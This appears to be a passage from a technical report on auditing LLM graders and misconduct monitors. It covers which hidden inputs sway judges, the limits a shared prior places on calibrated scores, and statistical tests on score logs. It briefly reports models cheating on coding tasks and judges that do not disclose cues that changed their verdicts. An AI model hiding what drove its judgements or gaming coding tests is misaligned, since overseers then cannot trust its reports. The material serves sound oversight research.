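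Averaging the changes over many cases can hide a large effect. In the two-signal example, if the event is true in half the cases, the notes raise B's log-odds by 0.85 as often as they lower them by the same amount, so the average change is zero. The auditor should instead average the squared changes and subtract the part that comes from variation between runs. The auditor should use every case or a random sample, because choosing only cases on which the graders disagreed would exaggerate the original gap.

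Adding a document also makes the input longer and may suggest to the grader that something is wrong. A control with an unrelated document of the same length can measure these effects, but such a document is not neutral. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a plausible but wrong document raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The auditor should therefore compare the added document with both an unrelated document and no document.

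### Studies that vary what graders see

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho ran the closest thing to a crossed experiment. They gave three LLM judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, the same generated text with and without its source. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims to check against documents, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good ones passed. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where chance is 0.5, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Seeing the source raised balanced accuracy by about 0.2, while the judges differed from each other by about 0.02. Two judges with the same accuracy can still disagree on many individual cases, so these figures don't show how much of the case-by-case disagreement came from access to the source.

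One of their examples shows why a better judge cannot make up for a missing input. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system answered that the passages it had retrieved did not say. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in any of three runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage gave a price range.

Even a small hidden input can matter, because a few leaked paragraphs could affect a grader nearly as much as a complete document. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the most relevant 11% of the source, its recall (the share of real errors it found) was 98% of its recall with the whole source.

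More information can also make a judge worse. For news summaries, placing a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added, probably because a good summary can differ from the reference. ExpertTest might miss such an input because it tests whether judgements fit the outcomes better than the record allows. The rerun test would detect it because it checks for any change in the scores.

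Different parts of an added input can have different effects. When Kumar and colleagues varied four inputs independently, the source accounted for all of the improvement in error detection, raising recall by 0.322. Stating the requirements reduced false complaints the most, and showing the question did not improve either measure. These measurements come from one company, and most of its theory-based quantitative predictions failed, so the effect sizes may not carry over to agent transcripts.

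Slater and colleagues found a related problem when they varied the inputs to the AI model that designs test scenarios, rather than the inputs to the judges. Giving that model records of the tested model's earlier behaviour on a benchmark raised the judges' scores for cheating on coding tasks in all four pairs of models, in one pair from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. But the records came with the benchmark's abstract, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase. An auditor who tests a leaked file together with its title or summary therefore needs a separate condition for each part.

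Monitors may also differ in whether they see an agent's reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compared judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw the reasoning. The researchers then disrupted the reasoning by inserting true but irrelevant facts, or replaced those facts with false ones. The judges responded to both fluency and factual accuracy. A monitor that sees the reasoning may therefore score a case differently partly because the reasoning reads well.

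Graders often do not disclose what influenced them. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented dates and authors to the responses that LLM judges compared. The judges favoured responses labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950, and those labelled as human work over those labelled as an LLM's. On creative writing, swapping the human and LLM labels shifted verdicts by 16% for GPT-4o and 22% for a Gemini model. The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels. These are older models, but an auditor can measure the same effect in current ones with two rates defined in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026): how often a verdict changes when a cue changes, and how often the judge acknowledges the cue in its explanation. If verdicts change often but judges rarely acknowledge the cue, searching their explanations for hidden inputs will miss many of them.

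A grader may also receive an input, as the record shows, but ignore it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines judges that should mark an answer against a supplied reference but fail to do so because of what they already know. An auditor can test for this by giving both graders an altered reference. If A's verdicts follow the alteration and B's do not, the graders had the same inputs but B was marking from memory.

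## The limits a shared prior sets on how far scores can diverge

An auditor may have only a log of paired scores, without outcomes, a way to rerun the graders, or knowledge of which grader saw more. The auditor can still test the assumption that both graders are calibrated and share a prior. Whatever each grader saw, this assumption rules out some joint distributions of scores, so a log that clearly follows one of those distributions contradicts the assumption.

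Calibrated graders with the same prior must have the same average score, because each average equals the share of cases in which the event is true. To test this, the auditor takes the difference between the two scores on each case and divides the mean difference by its standard error. Suppose the scores differ by 0.8 on 28% of 1,000 cases, equally often in each direction, and match on the rest. The standard error of the mean difference is 0.013, so a gap of about 0.026 between the averages would reject equality at the 5% level.

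Equal averages do not guarantee that two graders' scores are consistent with a shared prior. In the impossible log described earlier, both graders average 0.5, but one scores 0.7 on exactly the cases where the other scores 0.3.

### The condition for two graders

Let *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> be the scores of graders 1 and 2, and let *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> be any sets of scores. E[*x*<sub>1</sub>; *A*<sub>1</sub>] is the average of *x*<sub>1</sub> over all cases, with scores outside *A*<sub>1</sub> counted as zero. For example, if grader 1 gives half the cases a score of 0.9, E[*x*<sub>1</sub>; {0.9}] is 0.45.

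Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) worked out exactly which joint distributions two graders can produce. In the form that Arieli and colleagues give, a distribution is feasible if and only if, for every choice of *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>,

P(*x*<sub>1</sub> ∈ *A*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> ∉ *A*<sub>2</sub>) ≥ E[*x*<sub>1</sub>; *A*<sub>1</sub>] − E[*x*<sub>2</sub>; *A*<sub>2</sub>],

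and the same holds with the graders' roles exchanged. If the averages are equal, the mirror inequality follows from this one when both sets are replaced by their complements, so an auditor who has checked the averages needs only one of the two.

It takes a few lines to prove that feasible scores satisfy the inequality. Since grader 1 is calibrated, E[*x*<sub>1</sub>; *A*<sub>1</sub>] is the probability that the event is true and *x*<sub>1</sub> is in *A*<sub>1</sub>. The same is true of grader 2, so the right-hand side equals

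P(event, *x*<sub>1</sub> ∈ *A*<sub>1</sub>) − P(event, *x*<sub>2</sub> ∈ *A*<sub>2</sub>).

Any true case that counts towards the first probability but not the second has *x*<sub>1</sub> in *A*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> outside *A*<sub>2</sub>. The first probability therefore exceeds the second by at most P(event, *x*<sub>1</sub> ∈ *A*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> ∉ *A*<sub>2</sub>), which is no greater than the left-hand side.

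Arieli and colleagues call this result a quantitative agreement theorem. If grader 1's score is in *A*<sub>1</sub> exactly when grader 2's is in *A*<sub>2</sub>, the left-hand sides of both inequalities are zero, and the graders' average scores on those cases must be equal, which is Aumann's theorem. If these two events nearly always happen together, the inequalities limit how far apart the averages can be.

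The converse, that any distribution satisfying the inequalities is feasible, is harder to prove. The cases can be arranged in a table with a row for each score of grader 1 and a column for each score of grader 2. If grader 1 scored 500 cases 0.9, that row must contain 450 true cases, and each column has a similar quota. No cell can contain more true cases than it has cases. Arieli and colleagues use a theorem of Kellerer and Strassen to show that the quotas can all be met unless the inequality fails for some *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>. For a finite table, the true cases are like water flowing from rows to columns through pipes, with each pipe's width limited by the number of cases in a cell. The quotas can be met unless there is a bottleneck, and each bottleneck corresponds to a choice of *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>.

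Once the quotas are met, suitable signals are easy to construct. The outcome is drawn with the prior probability. A pair of scores is then drawn from the table's true cases if the outcome is true, or from its false cases if it is false, and each grader is shown only its own score. Each grader's posterior then equals the score it was shown.

### Graders that score only 0.9 or 0.1

Suppose two graders each score 0.9 on half the cases and 0.1 on the other half. Take *A*<sub>1</sub> = {0.9} and *A*<sub>2</sub> = {0.1}. The right-hand side of the inequality is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, so both graders must score 0.9 on at least 40% of cases. Because each uses 0.9 half the time, both must also score 0.1 on at least 40%. They must therefore give the same score on at least 80% of cases, whatever information each has seen.

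Suppose the two graders agree on only 72% of 1,000 logged cases. The middle columns of the table show how to meet the quotas at 80% agreement.

| Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Cases at 80% agreement | True cases among them | Cases at 72% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 400 | 400 | 360 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 50 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 100 | 50 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 400 | 0 | 360 |

At 72% agreement, the two graders can't both be calibrated. If grader 1 is calibrated, 450 of the 500 cases it scored 0.9 are true. Grader 2 scored at most 360 of those true cases 0.9, so it must have scored at least 90 of them 0.1. But if grader 2 is calibrated, only 50 of the cases it scored 0.1 are true.

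Arieli and colleagues also explain the inequality as a trade. A mediator deals in tickets that pay $1 if the event is true. Whenever grader 1 scores 0.9, the mediator sells it a ticket for $0.90, and whenever grader 2 scores 0.1, the mediator buys a ticket from it for $0.10. Calibrated graders break even on average at these prices, so the mediator should too. Over the 1,000 cases, the mediator receives $450 for the tickets it sells and spends $50 on the tickets it buys. On the 360 cases that both graders score 0.9, it sells a ticket without buying one, so it may have to pay up to $1 per case. That leaves a profit of at least $40 whatever the outcomes are, so the graders cannot both be calibrated.

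More generally, if each grader scores half the cases *r* and the other half 1 − *r*, with *r* above 1/2, Arieli and colleagues show that the graders must agree on at least a fraction 2*r* − 1 of the cases. The table compares this minimum with how often graders agree when each sees one signal that is correct with probability *r* and the two signals are independent given the truth.

| Scores | Lowest feasible agreement | Agreement with one independent signal each |
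|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 20% | 52% |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 40% | 58% |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 60% | 68% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 80% | 82% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 98% | 98.02% |

Confident graders with ordinary, separate evidence disagree almost as often as calibration allows, so a small increase in disagreement would exceed the limit. The test rules out much less when graders are cautious. For example, graders that score every case 2/3 or 1/3 can disagree on two thirds of cases and still be calibrated, if the event is true whenever both score 2/3, false whenever both score 1/3, and true in half of the disputed cases.

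Scores can be feasible even when they are uncorrelated. Suppose two graders' scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the event is true exactly when the scores add up to more than 1. If grader 1 scores 0.7, the event is true when grader 2 scores above 0.3, which happens 70% of the time. The same reasoning applies to any score from either grader, so both are calibrated.

### Rare events

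The condition also applies when misconduct is rare and most scores are close to zero. Suppose each of two monitors scores 30 of 1,000 transcripts at 0.5 and the rest at 0.005, and no transcript gets 0.5 from both. They give the same score on 94% of transcripts, which looks like good agreement.

These scores are still infeasible. Monitor 1's scores of 0.5 imply 15 true cases, all on transcripts that monitor 2 scored 0.005, but monitor 2's scores of 0.005 imply fewer than 5 true cases in total. To be calibrated with one prior, the monitors would need to have at least 11 of their 30 suspicious transcripts in common. An auditor of rare events should therefore check how much the high scores overlap, because overall agreement mostly reflects the innocent cases.

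### The linear program

Meeting the quotas means finding a probability of the event for each cell of the table so that together they satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. This is a linear program. Burdzy and Pitman state the general condition that there must be a function of both scores, with values between 0 and 1, whose average given either grader's score equals that score. Cichomski and Osękowski (2023) write this condition out for finitely many scores in *Coherent Distributions on the Square*.

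Let *n<sub>ij</sub>* be the number of cases on which grader 1 gives score *a<sub>i</sub>* and grader 2 gives score *b<sub>j</sub>*, and let *q<sub>ij</sub>* be the unknown probability of the event in those cases. The program looks for values of *q<sub>ij</sub>* such that

- Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *n<sub>ij</sub>q<sub>ij</sub>* = *a<sub>i</sub>* Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *n<sub>ij</sub>* for every score of grader 1,
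- Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *n<sub>ij</sub>q<sub>ij</sub>* = *b<sub>j</sub>* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *n<sub>ij</sub>* for every score of grader 2,
- 0 ≤ *q<sub>ij</sub>* ≤ 1 for every pair of scores.

With ten bins for each grader, there are 100 unknowns and 20 equations, which standard software solves immediately. Equal averages need no separate equation, because adding up either grader's equations gives the same total number of true cases.

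There are often many solutions, so a single solution should not be read as an estimate of which cases the event is true in. Suppose two graders score every case 0.9 or 0.1 and agree on 90% of 1,000 cases. In one solution, the event is true in all 100 disputed cases, 400 of the 450 that both score 0.9, and none of the 450 that both score 0.1. In another, it is true in none of the disputed cases, all 450 that both score 0.9, and 50 that both score 0.1. Both solutions match the scores exactly, so a feasible log may contain no information about which grader is right when they differ.

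### Bounds on large gaps

Simpler checks use only the size of the gap between the scores. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, proved that for any *d* above 1/2, the probability of a gap of at least *d* between two calibrated graders with one prior is at most

2(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*).

This bound is sharp, meaning that some pair of graders reaches it. Their proof is long, but they also reproduce a short argument by Jim Pitman that gives the slightly weaker limit 2(1 − *d*). For *d* = 0.8, a gap that large requires one score of at most 0.2 and one of at least 0.8. If the event is true, the grader with the low score is wrong, which happens in at most 20% of the cases it scores that low. If the event is false, the grader with the high score is wrong, which happens in at most 20% of the cases it scores that high. A grader's low-scored and high-scored cases don't overlap, so each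 grader is wrong in this way in at most 20% of all cases, and the gap occurs in at most 40%.

Under a shared prior, two graders' scores can differ by at least 0.8 on at most 33% of cases, and this bound is sharp. The log with 72% agreement has a gap of 0.8 on 28% of cases, so it passes this check although it fails the full condition. The bound is too loose here because it allows for graders who are certain. For example, graders can reach it if, out of every six cases, both score 0.8 on four true ones, and on each of the two false ones, one scores 0.8 and the other scores 0. The grader who scores 0 is certain and correct. Graders whose scores stay between 0.1 and 0.9 are never certain, and the full condition allows them to differ by 0.8 on only 20% of cases.

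The bound rules nothing out at a gap of exactly 1/2, because one grader may score every case 0.5 while the other correctly scores each case 0 or 1. The check is therefore useless for the two monitors with separate sets of suspicious transcripts, whose scores differ by at most 0.495.

Burdzy and Pitman show that the mean gap between two scores is at most 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the shared prior. This limit is 0.5 at a prior of 1/2 but only 0.039 at a prior of 2%, so it is more useful for rare events. Dividing it by *d* gives an upper bound on how often the gap can be *d* or more. At a prior of 2%, two monitors can differ by 0.8 or more on at most 4.9% of transcripts, far below the general bound of 33%.

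### The covariance bound

Calibrated scores can't be too negatively related either. Arieli and colleagues show that at a prior of 1/2, the covariance of two graders' scores is at least −1/32. They prove it geometrically, but a little algebra also works and covers other priors. Let *u* and *v* be the two scores minus *p*, and let *w* be 1 − *p* if the event is true and −*p* if it is false. Calibration implies that E[*uw*] = E[*u*²] and E[*vw*] = E[*v*²], while E[*w*²] = *p*(1 − *p*). A square cannot have a negative average, so

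0 ≤ E[(*u* + *v* − *w*/2)²] = 2E[*uv*] + *p*(1 − *p*)/4.

The covariance E[*uv*] is therefore at least −*p*(1 − *p*)/8, which is −1/32 when *p* is 1/2. Using *w* instead of *w*/2 shows that the mean squared gap is at most *p*(1 − *p*), which Arieli and colleagues also prove.

At a prior of 1/2, the graders' scores reach a covariance of −1/32 if they always add up to 1.25 when the event is true and 0.75 when it is false. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, grader 1 scores 3/4 or 1/4 and grader 2 scores 0, 1/2 or 1. Whenever grader 2 scores 0 or 1, grader 1 leans the wrong way. In 1,000 cases, grader 1 scores 3/4 on 125 cases where the event is false and grader 2 scores 0, and 1/4 on 125 cases where the event is true and grader 2 scores 1.

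The auditor has to use the covariance here because a shared prior puts no useful limit on the correlation. Burdzy and Pitman give a family of examples in which the correlation comes arbitrarily close to −1. In one of them, one case in every 19 is true, and both graders score it 0.1. The other 18 are false, and on each of these one grader gives 0.1 and the other gives 0. Each grader gives the higher score on nine of them. Both graders are calibrated, yet the correlation between their scores is −0.9.

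The table applies all these checks to the two infeasible logs.

| Check | Limit, 0.9/0.1 log | Observed | Limit, rare-event log | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a gap of 0.8 or more | at most 33% | 28% | at most 4.9% | 0% |
| Mean gap | at most 0.50 | 0.22 | at most 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Mean squared gap | at most 0.25 | 0.18 | at most 0.019 | 0.015 |
| Covariance | at least −0.031 | 0.070 | at least −0.0024 | −0.0002 |
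| Cases that both score high | at least 400 | 360 | at least 11 | 0 |

Both logs fail only the last check, which comes from the full condition. The 0.9/0.1 log has a correlation of 0.44, so even positively correlated scores can be infeasible. The simpler checks are useful when the auditor has only summary figures, such as a mean gap in a published report. When the paired scores are available, it is better to test the full condition too.

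### Three or more graders

With three graders, every pair can pass the test even though the three together are infeasible. Suppose three graders always give the scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in some order, and each of the six orders is equally common. Any two graders are feasible because the linear program for a pair has a solution in which the event has probability 0.3 when the scores are 0.4 and 0.5, probability 0.5 when they are 0.4 and 0.6, and probability 0.7 when they are 0.5 and 0.6.

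On each case, exactly one of the three graders gives a score of 0.6. If all three are calibrated, the event is true in 60% of the cases that each grader scores 0.6. Together these cases make up the whole log, so the event must be true in 60% of all cases. The same reasoning with the scores of 0.4 gives 40%, so the graders cannot all be calibrated. An auditor who compared the graders two at a time would miss this contradiction because it depends on the third grader's scores.

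Arieli and colleagues give a similar example with three independent scores, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every pair is feasible, as shown above. A mediator who sells a ticket to each grader that scores above 2/3, and buys one from each grader that scores below 1/3, takes in 2/3 of a dollar per case on average. Supplying the missing tickets costs at most 5/9 of a dollar on average, so the mediator would make an average profit whatever the cases' outcomes.

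For any number of graders, Arieli and colleagues prove that scores are feasible exactly when no such scheme guarantees the mediator an expected profit. In a scheme, the mediator may sell a grader up to one ticket at some scores and buy up to one from the same grader at others. With three graders, the auditor can miss a violation by checking only schemes in which each grader only buys or only sells, and trades one whole ticket at a time.

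The linear program extends more easily to additional graders. It needs one unknown for each combination of scores and one equation for each score of each grader. With three graders and ten bins each, it has 1,000 unknowns and 30 equations. But each further grader multiplies the number of unknowns by ten, and most combinations will soon contain no cases.

Independence also becomes harder to sustain as graders are added. Arieli and colleagues prove that any distribution of varying scores becomes infeasible if enough graders follow it independently. If each grader gives 0.7 half the time and 0.3 the other half, two or three graders can be independent but four cannot. This is because the average of many independent scores is nearly the same on every case, while calibrated graders' scores must average higher on true cases than on false ones.

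The limit on large gaps also rises with the number of graders. In *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, Cichomski and Osękowski (2022) prove that the highest and lowest scores from *n* graders who share a prior can differ by *d* or more in at most a fraction *n*(1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*) of cases, or in all cases if this exceeds 1. For a gap of 0.8, the limit is 33% for two graders, 50% for three and 100% for six. An auditor who finds a gap of 0.8 among six graders in every case therefore cannot reject a shared prior on that basis alone.

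### Sampling error

A real log will almost never satisfy the linear program exactly, even if the graders are perfectly calibrated, because their average scores will differ slightly by chance. The auditor needs to know whether the violation is too large to be due to chance.

If the auditor picked *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> before looking at the log, this is a test of a single mean. For each case, compute

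*D* = *x*<sub>1</sub>·[*x*<sub>1</sub> ∈ *A*<sub>1</sub>] − *x*<sub>2</sub>·[*x*<sub>2</sub> ∈ *A*<sub>2</sub>] − [*x*<sub>1</sub> ∈ *A*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> ∉ *A*<sub>2</sub>],

where a bracket is 1 if the statement in it holds and 0 otherwise. Feasibility requires the expected value of *D* to be zero or less. In the log with 72% agreement, *D* is −0.1 where the graders agree, 0.8 where grader 1 scores 0.9 and grader 2 scores 0.1, and 0 in the reverse situation. Its mean is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.0098, so the violation is 4.1 standard errors.

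A cruder calculation treats the required 0.40 as fixed and the observed 0.36 as a simple proportion. With 1,000 cases, that proportion has a standard error of 0.015, so the shortfall is only about 2.6 standard errors. But the 0.40 comes from the same cases, and its sampling error partly cancels the error in the 0.36. Working with *D* accounts for this. Comparing the 72% agreement with the required 80% gives a shortfall of 5.6 standard errors, but the 80% is based on the assumption that each grader uses each score exactly half the time.

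Usually the auditor doesn't know in advance which sets to test. With ten bins per grader, there are 1,024 possible sets for each, or about a million pairs. The auditor needs to try only the 1,024 choices of *A*<sub>2</sub>, because each one determines the *A*<sub>1</sub> that gives the largest violation. A score *x* belongs in that *A*<sub>1</sub> if, among the cases grader 1 scored *x*, the share that grader 2 scored outside *A*<sub>2</sub> is less than *x*.

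Testing only the obvious sets, such as all scores above a threshold, is quicker but can miss violations. Arieli and colleagues construct a distribution that passes for every pair of intervals but is infeasible. In 1,000 cases, it looks like this:

| Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 0.5 | 450 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 0.475 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.475 | 1 | 25 |

Grader 2 scores 0.5 on exactly the 950 cases that grader 1 scores either 0.225 or 0.75. Grader 1's scores imply 476.25 true cases among them, and grader 2's imply 475. Any interval that contains 0.225 and 0.75 also contains 0.475, another of grader 1's scores, so a search over intervals never makes this comparison. The violation is only about one case in 1,000, too small to detect in any realistic log. The example therefore proves that checking intervals is not enough, but it doesn't show that interval checks often miss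 much in practice.

Searching for the largest violation and then testing it on the same cases would produce false alarms, because the search picks out chance patterns. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the sets on a random half of the log and computing *D* on the other half. Testing on fewer cases reduces the test's power, and in the example the violation falls from 4.1 to about 2.9 standard errors. The auditor can recover some of the lost power by swapping the halves, running the test again, and doubling the smaller of the two p-values.

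A bootstrap gives a standard error without a formula. The auditor draws 1,000 cases from the log with replacement, recomputes the mean of *D*, and repeats this several thousand times. Each draw must keep a case's two scores together, because the test examines how they are paired. If many transcripts come from the same coding task, the auditor should draw whole tasks rather than single transcripts. The sets must also stay the same in every resample. Searching for the largest violation in each resample adds new chance patterns to those already in the log, so it doesn't reliably show how large a violation chance would produce.

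Testing the whole linear program without splitting the log takes more specialised methods. *Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing* (2026) uses a measure of violation that is zero when the true program has a solution, and bounds its value in a sample by the sampling errors in the program's constraints. Similarly, if graders are calibrated, the true probabilities for each pair of scores nearly satisfy the equations for the log, so the smallest violation in the log cannot be much larger than the sampling error in those equations.

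A test that bins scores should replace each grader's scores within a bin with their average, not with the bin's midpoint. Suppose a monitor gives 900 transcripts scores between 0 and 0.1, with an average of 0.01. These scores imply 9 true cases, but the midpoint of 0.05 would imply 45. Binning with averages cannot make feasible scores infeasible, because a calibrated grader's average score in a bin equals the rate at which the event is true there. It can hide violations, because it removes differences within a bin. Wider bins therefore make the test more cautious, while very narrow ones leave too few cases in each cell to find the right sets.

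### What a pass or a failure means

A pass means only that some set of signals could have produced the log, not that the graders saw the same inputs. The transcript-only and notes-only graders from the earlier example share no input but still pass, because they agree on 58% of cases and the test requires only 40% agreement when scores are 0.7 or 0.3.

A pass also doesn't show that the graders are calibrated, because excessive caution hides violations. If both graders in the log with 72% agreement had written 0.7 wherever they wrote 0.9, and 0.3 wherever they wrote 0.1, the log would pass easily, even though the graders would have the same information and disagree on the same cases.

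If a failure is too large to be due to chance, the graders are not both calibrated to one prior. Overconfidence alone can cause this. In the same log, suppose the event is true in 86% of the cases that each grader scores 0.9 and in 14% of those that each scores 0.1. Scores of 0.86 and 0.14 would require 72% agreement, which matches the log, so an error of four percentage points is enough to explain the failure. That is well below the calibration errors of the LLM judges tested on JudgeBench. Random variation between runs has a similar effect because it makes some scores more extreme than the evidence justifies, so the auditor should average several runs where possible.

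If two graders have different priors, their average scores usually differ, so the auditor can detect this before testing any other sets. If the averages match but the log fails on another set, as this one does, overconfidence or noise is a more plausible explanation than different priors.

Outcomes from the disputed cases can show which grader is at fault. Grader 1 scored 140 cases 0.9 that grader 2 scored 0.1. If fewer than 90 of them are true, grader 1's scores of 0.9 were too high on this log. If more than 50 are true, grader 2's scores of 0.1 were too low. If the number is from 51 to 89, both graders' scores were off.

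## What agreement counts show when there is no answer key

If two graders return only verdicts and nobody knows the outcomes, the auditor has only a table of how often each pair of verdicts occurred. These counts set a minimum on the graders' errors, but estimating the actual error rates requires an assumption about how often the graders make the same mistake. The usual assumption is that their errors are independent, which is often false for LLM graders.

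### The disagreement bound

When a question has one right answer, at least one of two graders who disagree on it must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the disagreement rate. If the graders disagree on 12% of cases, at least one of them is wrong on 6% or more. This holds whatever the graders' inputs, priors and thresholds are.

With only two possible verdicts, exactly one grader is wrong in each disagreement, so

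*e<sub>A</sub>* + *e<sub>B</sub>* = *d* + 2*b*,

where *e<sub>A</sub>* and *e<sub>B</sub>* are the error rates, *d* is the disagreement rate and *b* is the share of cases on which both graders are wrong. The counts contain no information about *b*. At 12% disagreement, the average error rate is 6% if the graders are never wrong together and 16% if they are wrong together on 10% of cases. As Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, points out, full agreement excludes nothing, because both graders could be right on every case or wrong on every case.

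Knowing one grader's error rate narrows the possible range of the other's. If grader A is wrong on 2% of cases and grader B disagrees with A on 12%, B is wrong on 10% to 14%.

The bound is exact for the cases in the log. For future cases from the same source, the auditor has to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 cases, a 12% disagreement rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a safer claim is that at least one grader errs on about 5% or more of them.

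The bound also assumes that each case has a right answer. MT-Bench is a set of comparisons between LLM answers, and its human experts agreed about 80% of the time. If every comparison has a correct verdict, these experts must be wrong at least 10% of the time on average. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that anyone who builds an answer key from the votes of disagreeing experts should report what the disagreements imply about the experts' accuracy.

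### No-knowledge alarms

An auditor may want to know whether two graders both meet a standard, such as being right on at least 80% of the true cases and 80% of the false ones. Corrada-Emmanuel's "no-knowledge alarm" checks every possible answer key and fires if there is none under which both graders meet the standard. If a correct key exists, an alarm proves that at least one grader falls short, but it doesn't show which one.

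Suppose A flags 100 of 1,000 cases and B flags 400. If A caught at least 80% of the true cases, there are at most 125 of them, so at least 875 cases are false. B left only 600 cases unflagged, so B is right on at most 69% of the false cases. Under no possible answer key are both graders at least 80% accurate on both true and false cases, so the alarm fires.

There is a general limit behind this example. If both graders are right on a share *x* of the cases with a given label, then *x* times the number of those cases cannot exceed the number of times either grader used the label. Adding up over all labels gives

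*x* ≤ (1/*n*) Σ<sub>labels</sub> min(A's count, B's count),

where *n* is the number of cases. In the example, the limit is (100 + 600)/1,000 = 0.70. The calculation needs only each grader's totals, so it works even if the auditor cannot match verdicts to cases.

Comparing verdicts case by case can lower the limit on how well both graders could have done. Suppose A and B each flag 100 cases, but never the same one. Their totals alone are consistent with two perfect graders. But at most one grader flagged any given true case, so they cannot both have caught more than half of the true cases, and the alarm fires at any standard above 50%.

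The auditor can also rule out implausible answer keys. Corrada-Emmanuel's software package, NTQR, allows this when one label is known to be rare. In the first example, if at most 2% of cases are true, then at least 980 are false. B passed at most 600 of those, so the limit falls from 70% to 61%. According to NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer*, a linear program can compute the alarm in less than a second.

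### A published alarm that should not have fired

Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrates the alarm on 25 MT-Bench comparisons. A grader says that answer a is better, that answer b is better, or that they tie. One grader is the combined vote of the benchmark's own authors, and the other is GPT-4. He reports that the alarm fires at any required accuracy above 46% per label, which would include 50%. His item-by-item list of verdicts gives these counts:

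| Authors' verdict | GPT-4: a | GPT-4: b | GPT-4: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| b | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| tie | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 5 | 18 | 2 | 25 |

The claim fails if even one answer key puts both graders above 50% on every label. One such key matches the authors' labels wherever they chose a or b, and GPT-4's labels wherever the authors called a tie.

| Label in this key | Cases | Authors right | GPT-4 right |
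|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 5 (83%) | 4 (67%) |
| b | 17 | 10 (59%) | 16 (94%) |
| tie | 2 | 2 (100%) | 2 (100%) |

An alarm set at 50% should therefore not fire. GPT-4 chose b in seven cases that the authors called a tie. Changing the key's answer to a tie in one of those cases raises the lowest accuracy from 59% to 62.5%. No key gives a higher figure, so the alarm should fire only at standards above 62.5%.

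The article's text gives GPT-4's totals as 4, 18 and 3, while the list gives 5, 18 and 2, but this difference does not explain the error. With either set of totals, and without matching the graders' verdicts case by case, both graders could reach 67% on every label under some answer key. Corrada-Emmanuel's narrower claim about one particular key is correct. If the key contains 8 a's, 9 b's and 8 ties, GPT-4 can be right on at most a quarter of the ties, because it called only two. But the alarm has to check all 351 possible combinations of label counts.

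The example also shows that the alarm can stay off when both graders fail a 50% standard, because the failure cannot be proved from their agreement counts alone. Corrada-Emmanuel built a reference key from the votes of other human experts, with 4 a's, 14 b's and 7 ties. Against that key, each grader got one of the four a's right, and GPT-4 got none of the seven ties right.

### Estimating error rates with latent classes

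Latent-class models estimate error rates by treating the truth about each case as a hidden category. They usually assume that the graders' errors are independent given the truth. Under this assumption, among true cases, B is equally likely to flag a case whether or not A flags it, and the same holds among false cases.

Even with this assumption, two graders' verdicts on one pool of cases are not enough to determine the five unknowns: the share of true cases and, for each grader, the share of true cases it flags and the share of false cases it flags. The table of verdicts has four cells that add up to 100%, so it gives only three independent frequencies.

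In 1980, Hui and Walter proposed a solution for medical tests. A second pool with a different share of true cases adds three frequencies but only one unknown, if each grader's error rates are the same in both pools. That gives six frequencies for six unknowns.

Suppose grader A flags 80% of true cases and 10% of false ones, and grader B flags 70% of true cases and 20% of false ones. Half the cases in pool 1 and a tenth of those in pool 2 are true.

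| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| Only A flags | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| Only B flags | 16.0% | 17.6% |
| Neither flags | 39.0% | 65.4% |

The counts from Pool 1 alone are also consistent with A being a perfect grader, if 45% of cases are true and B flags 64% of the true cases and 29% of the false ones. They are equally consistent with B being perfect.

To solve for both pools, let *a<sub>k</sub>* and *b<sub>k</sub>* be the two graders' flag rates in pool *k*, and let *c<sub>k</sub>* be the share of cases that both flag minus *a<sub>k</sub>b<sub>k</sub>*. Let *s* be the share of true cases that A flags and *f* the share of false ones. With *m* = (*b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>)/(*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>), independence implies

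*a<sub>k</sub>*(*s* + *f*) − *sf* = *a<sub>k</sub>*² + *c<sub>k</sub>*/*m*.

The two pools give two linear equations in *s* + *f* and *sf*. Solving them gives *s* + *f* = 0.9 and *sf* = 0.08, so A's two rates are 0.8 and 0.1. The equations do not determine which rate applies to the true cases, so the auditor has to assume that A flags true cases more often than false ones.

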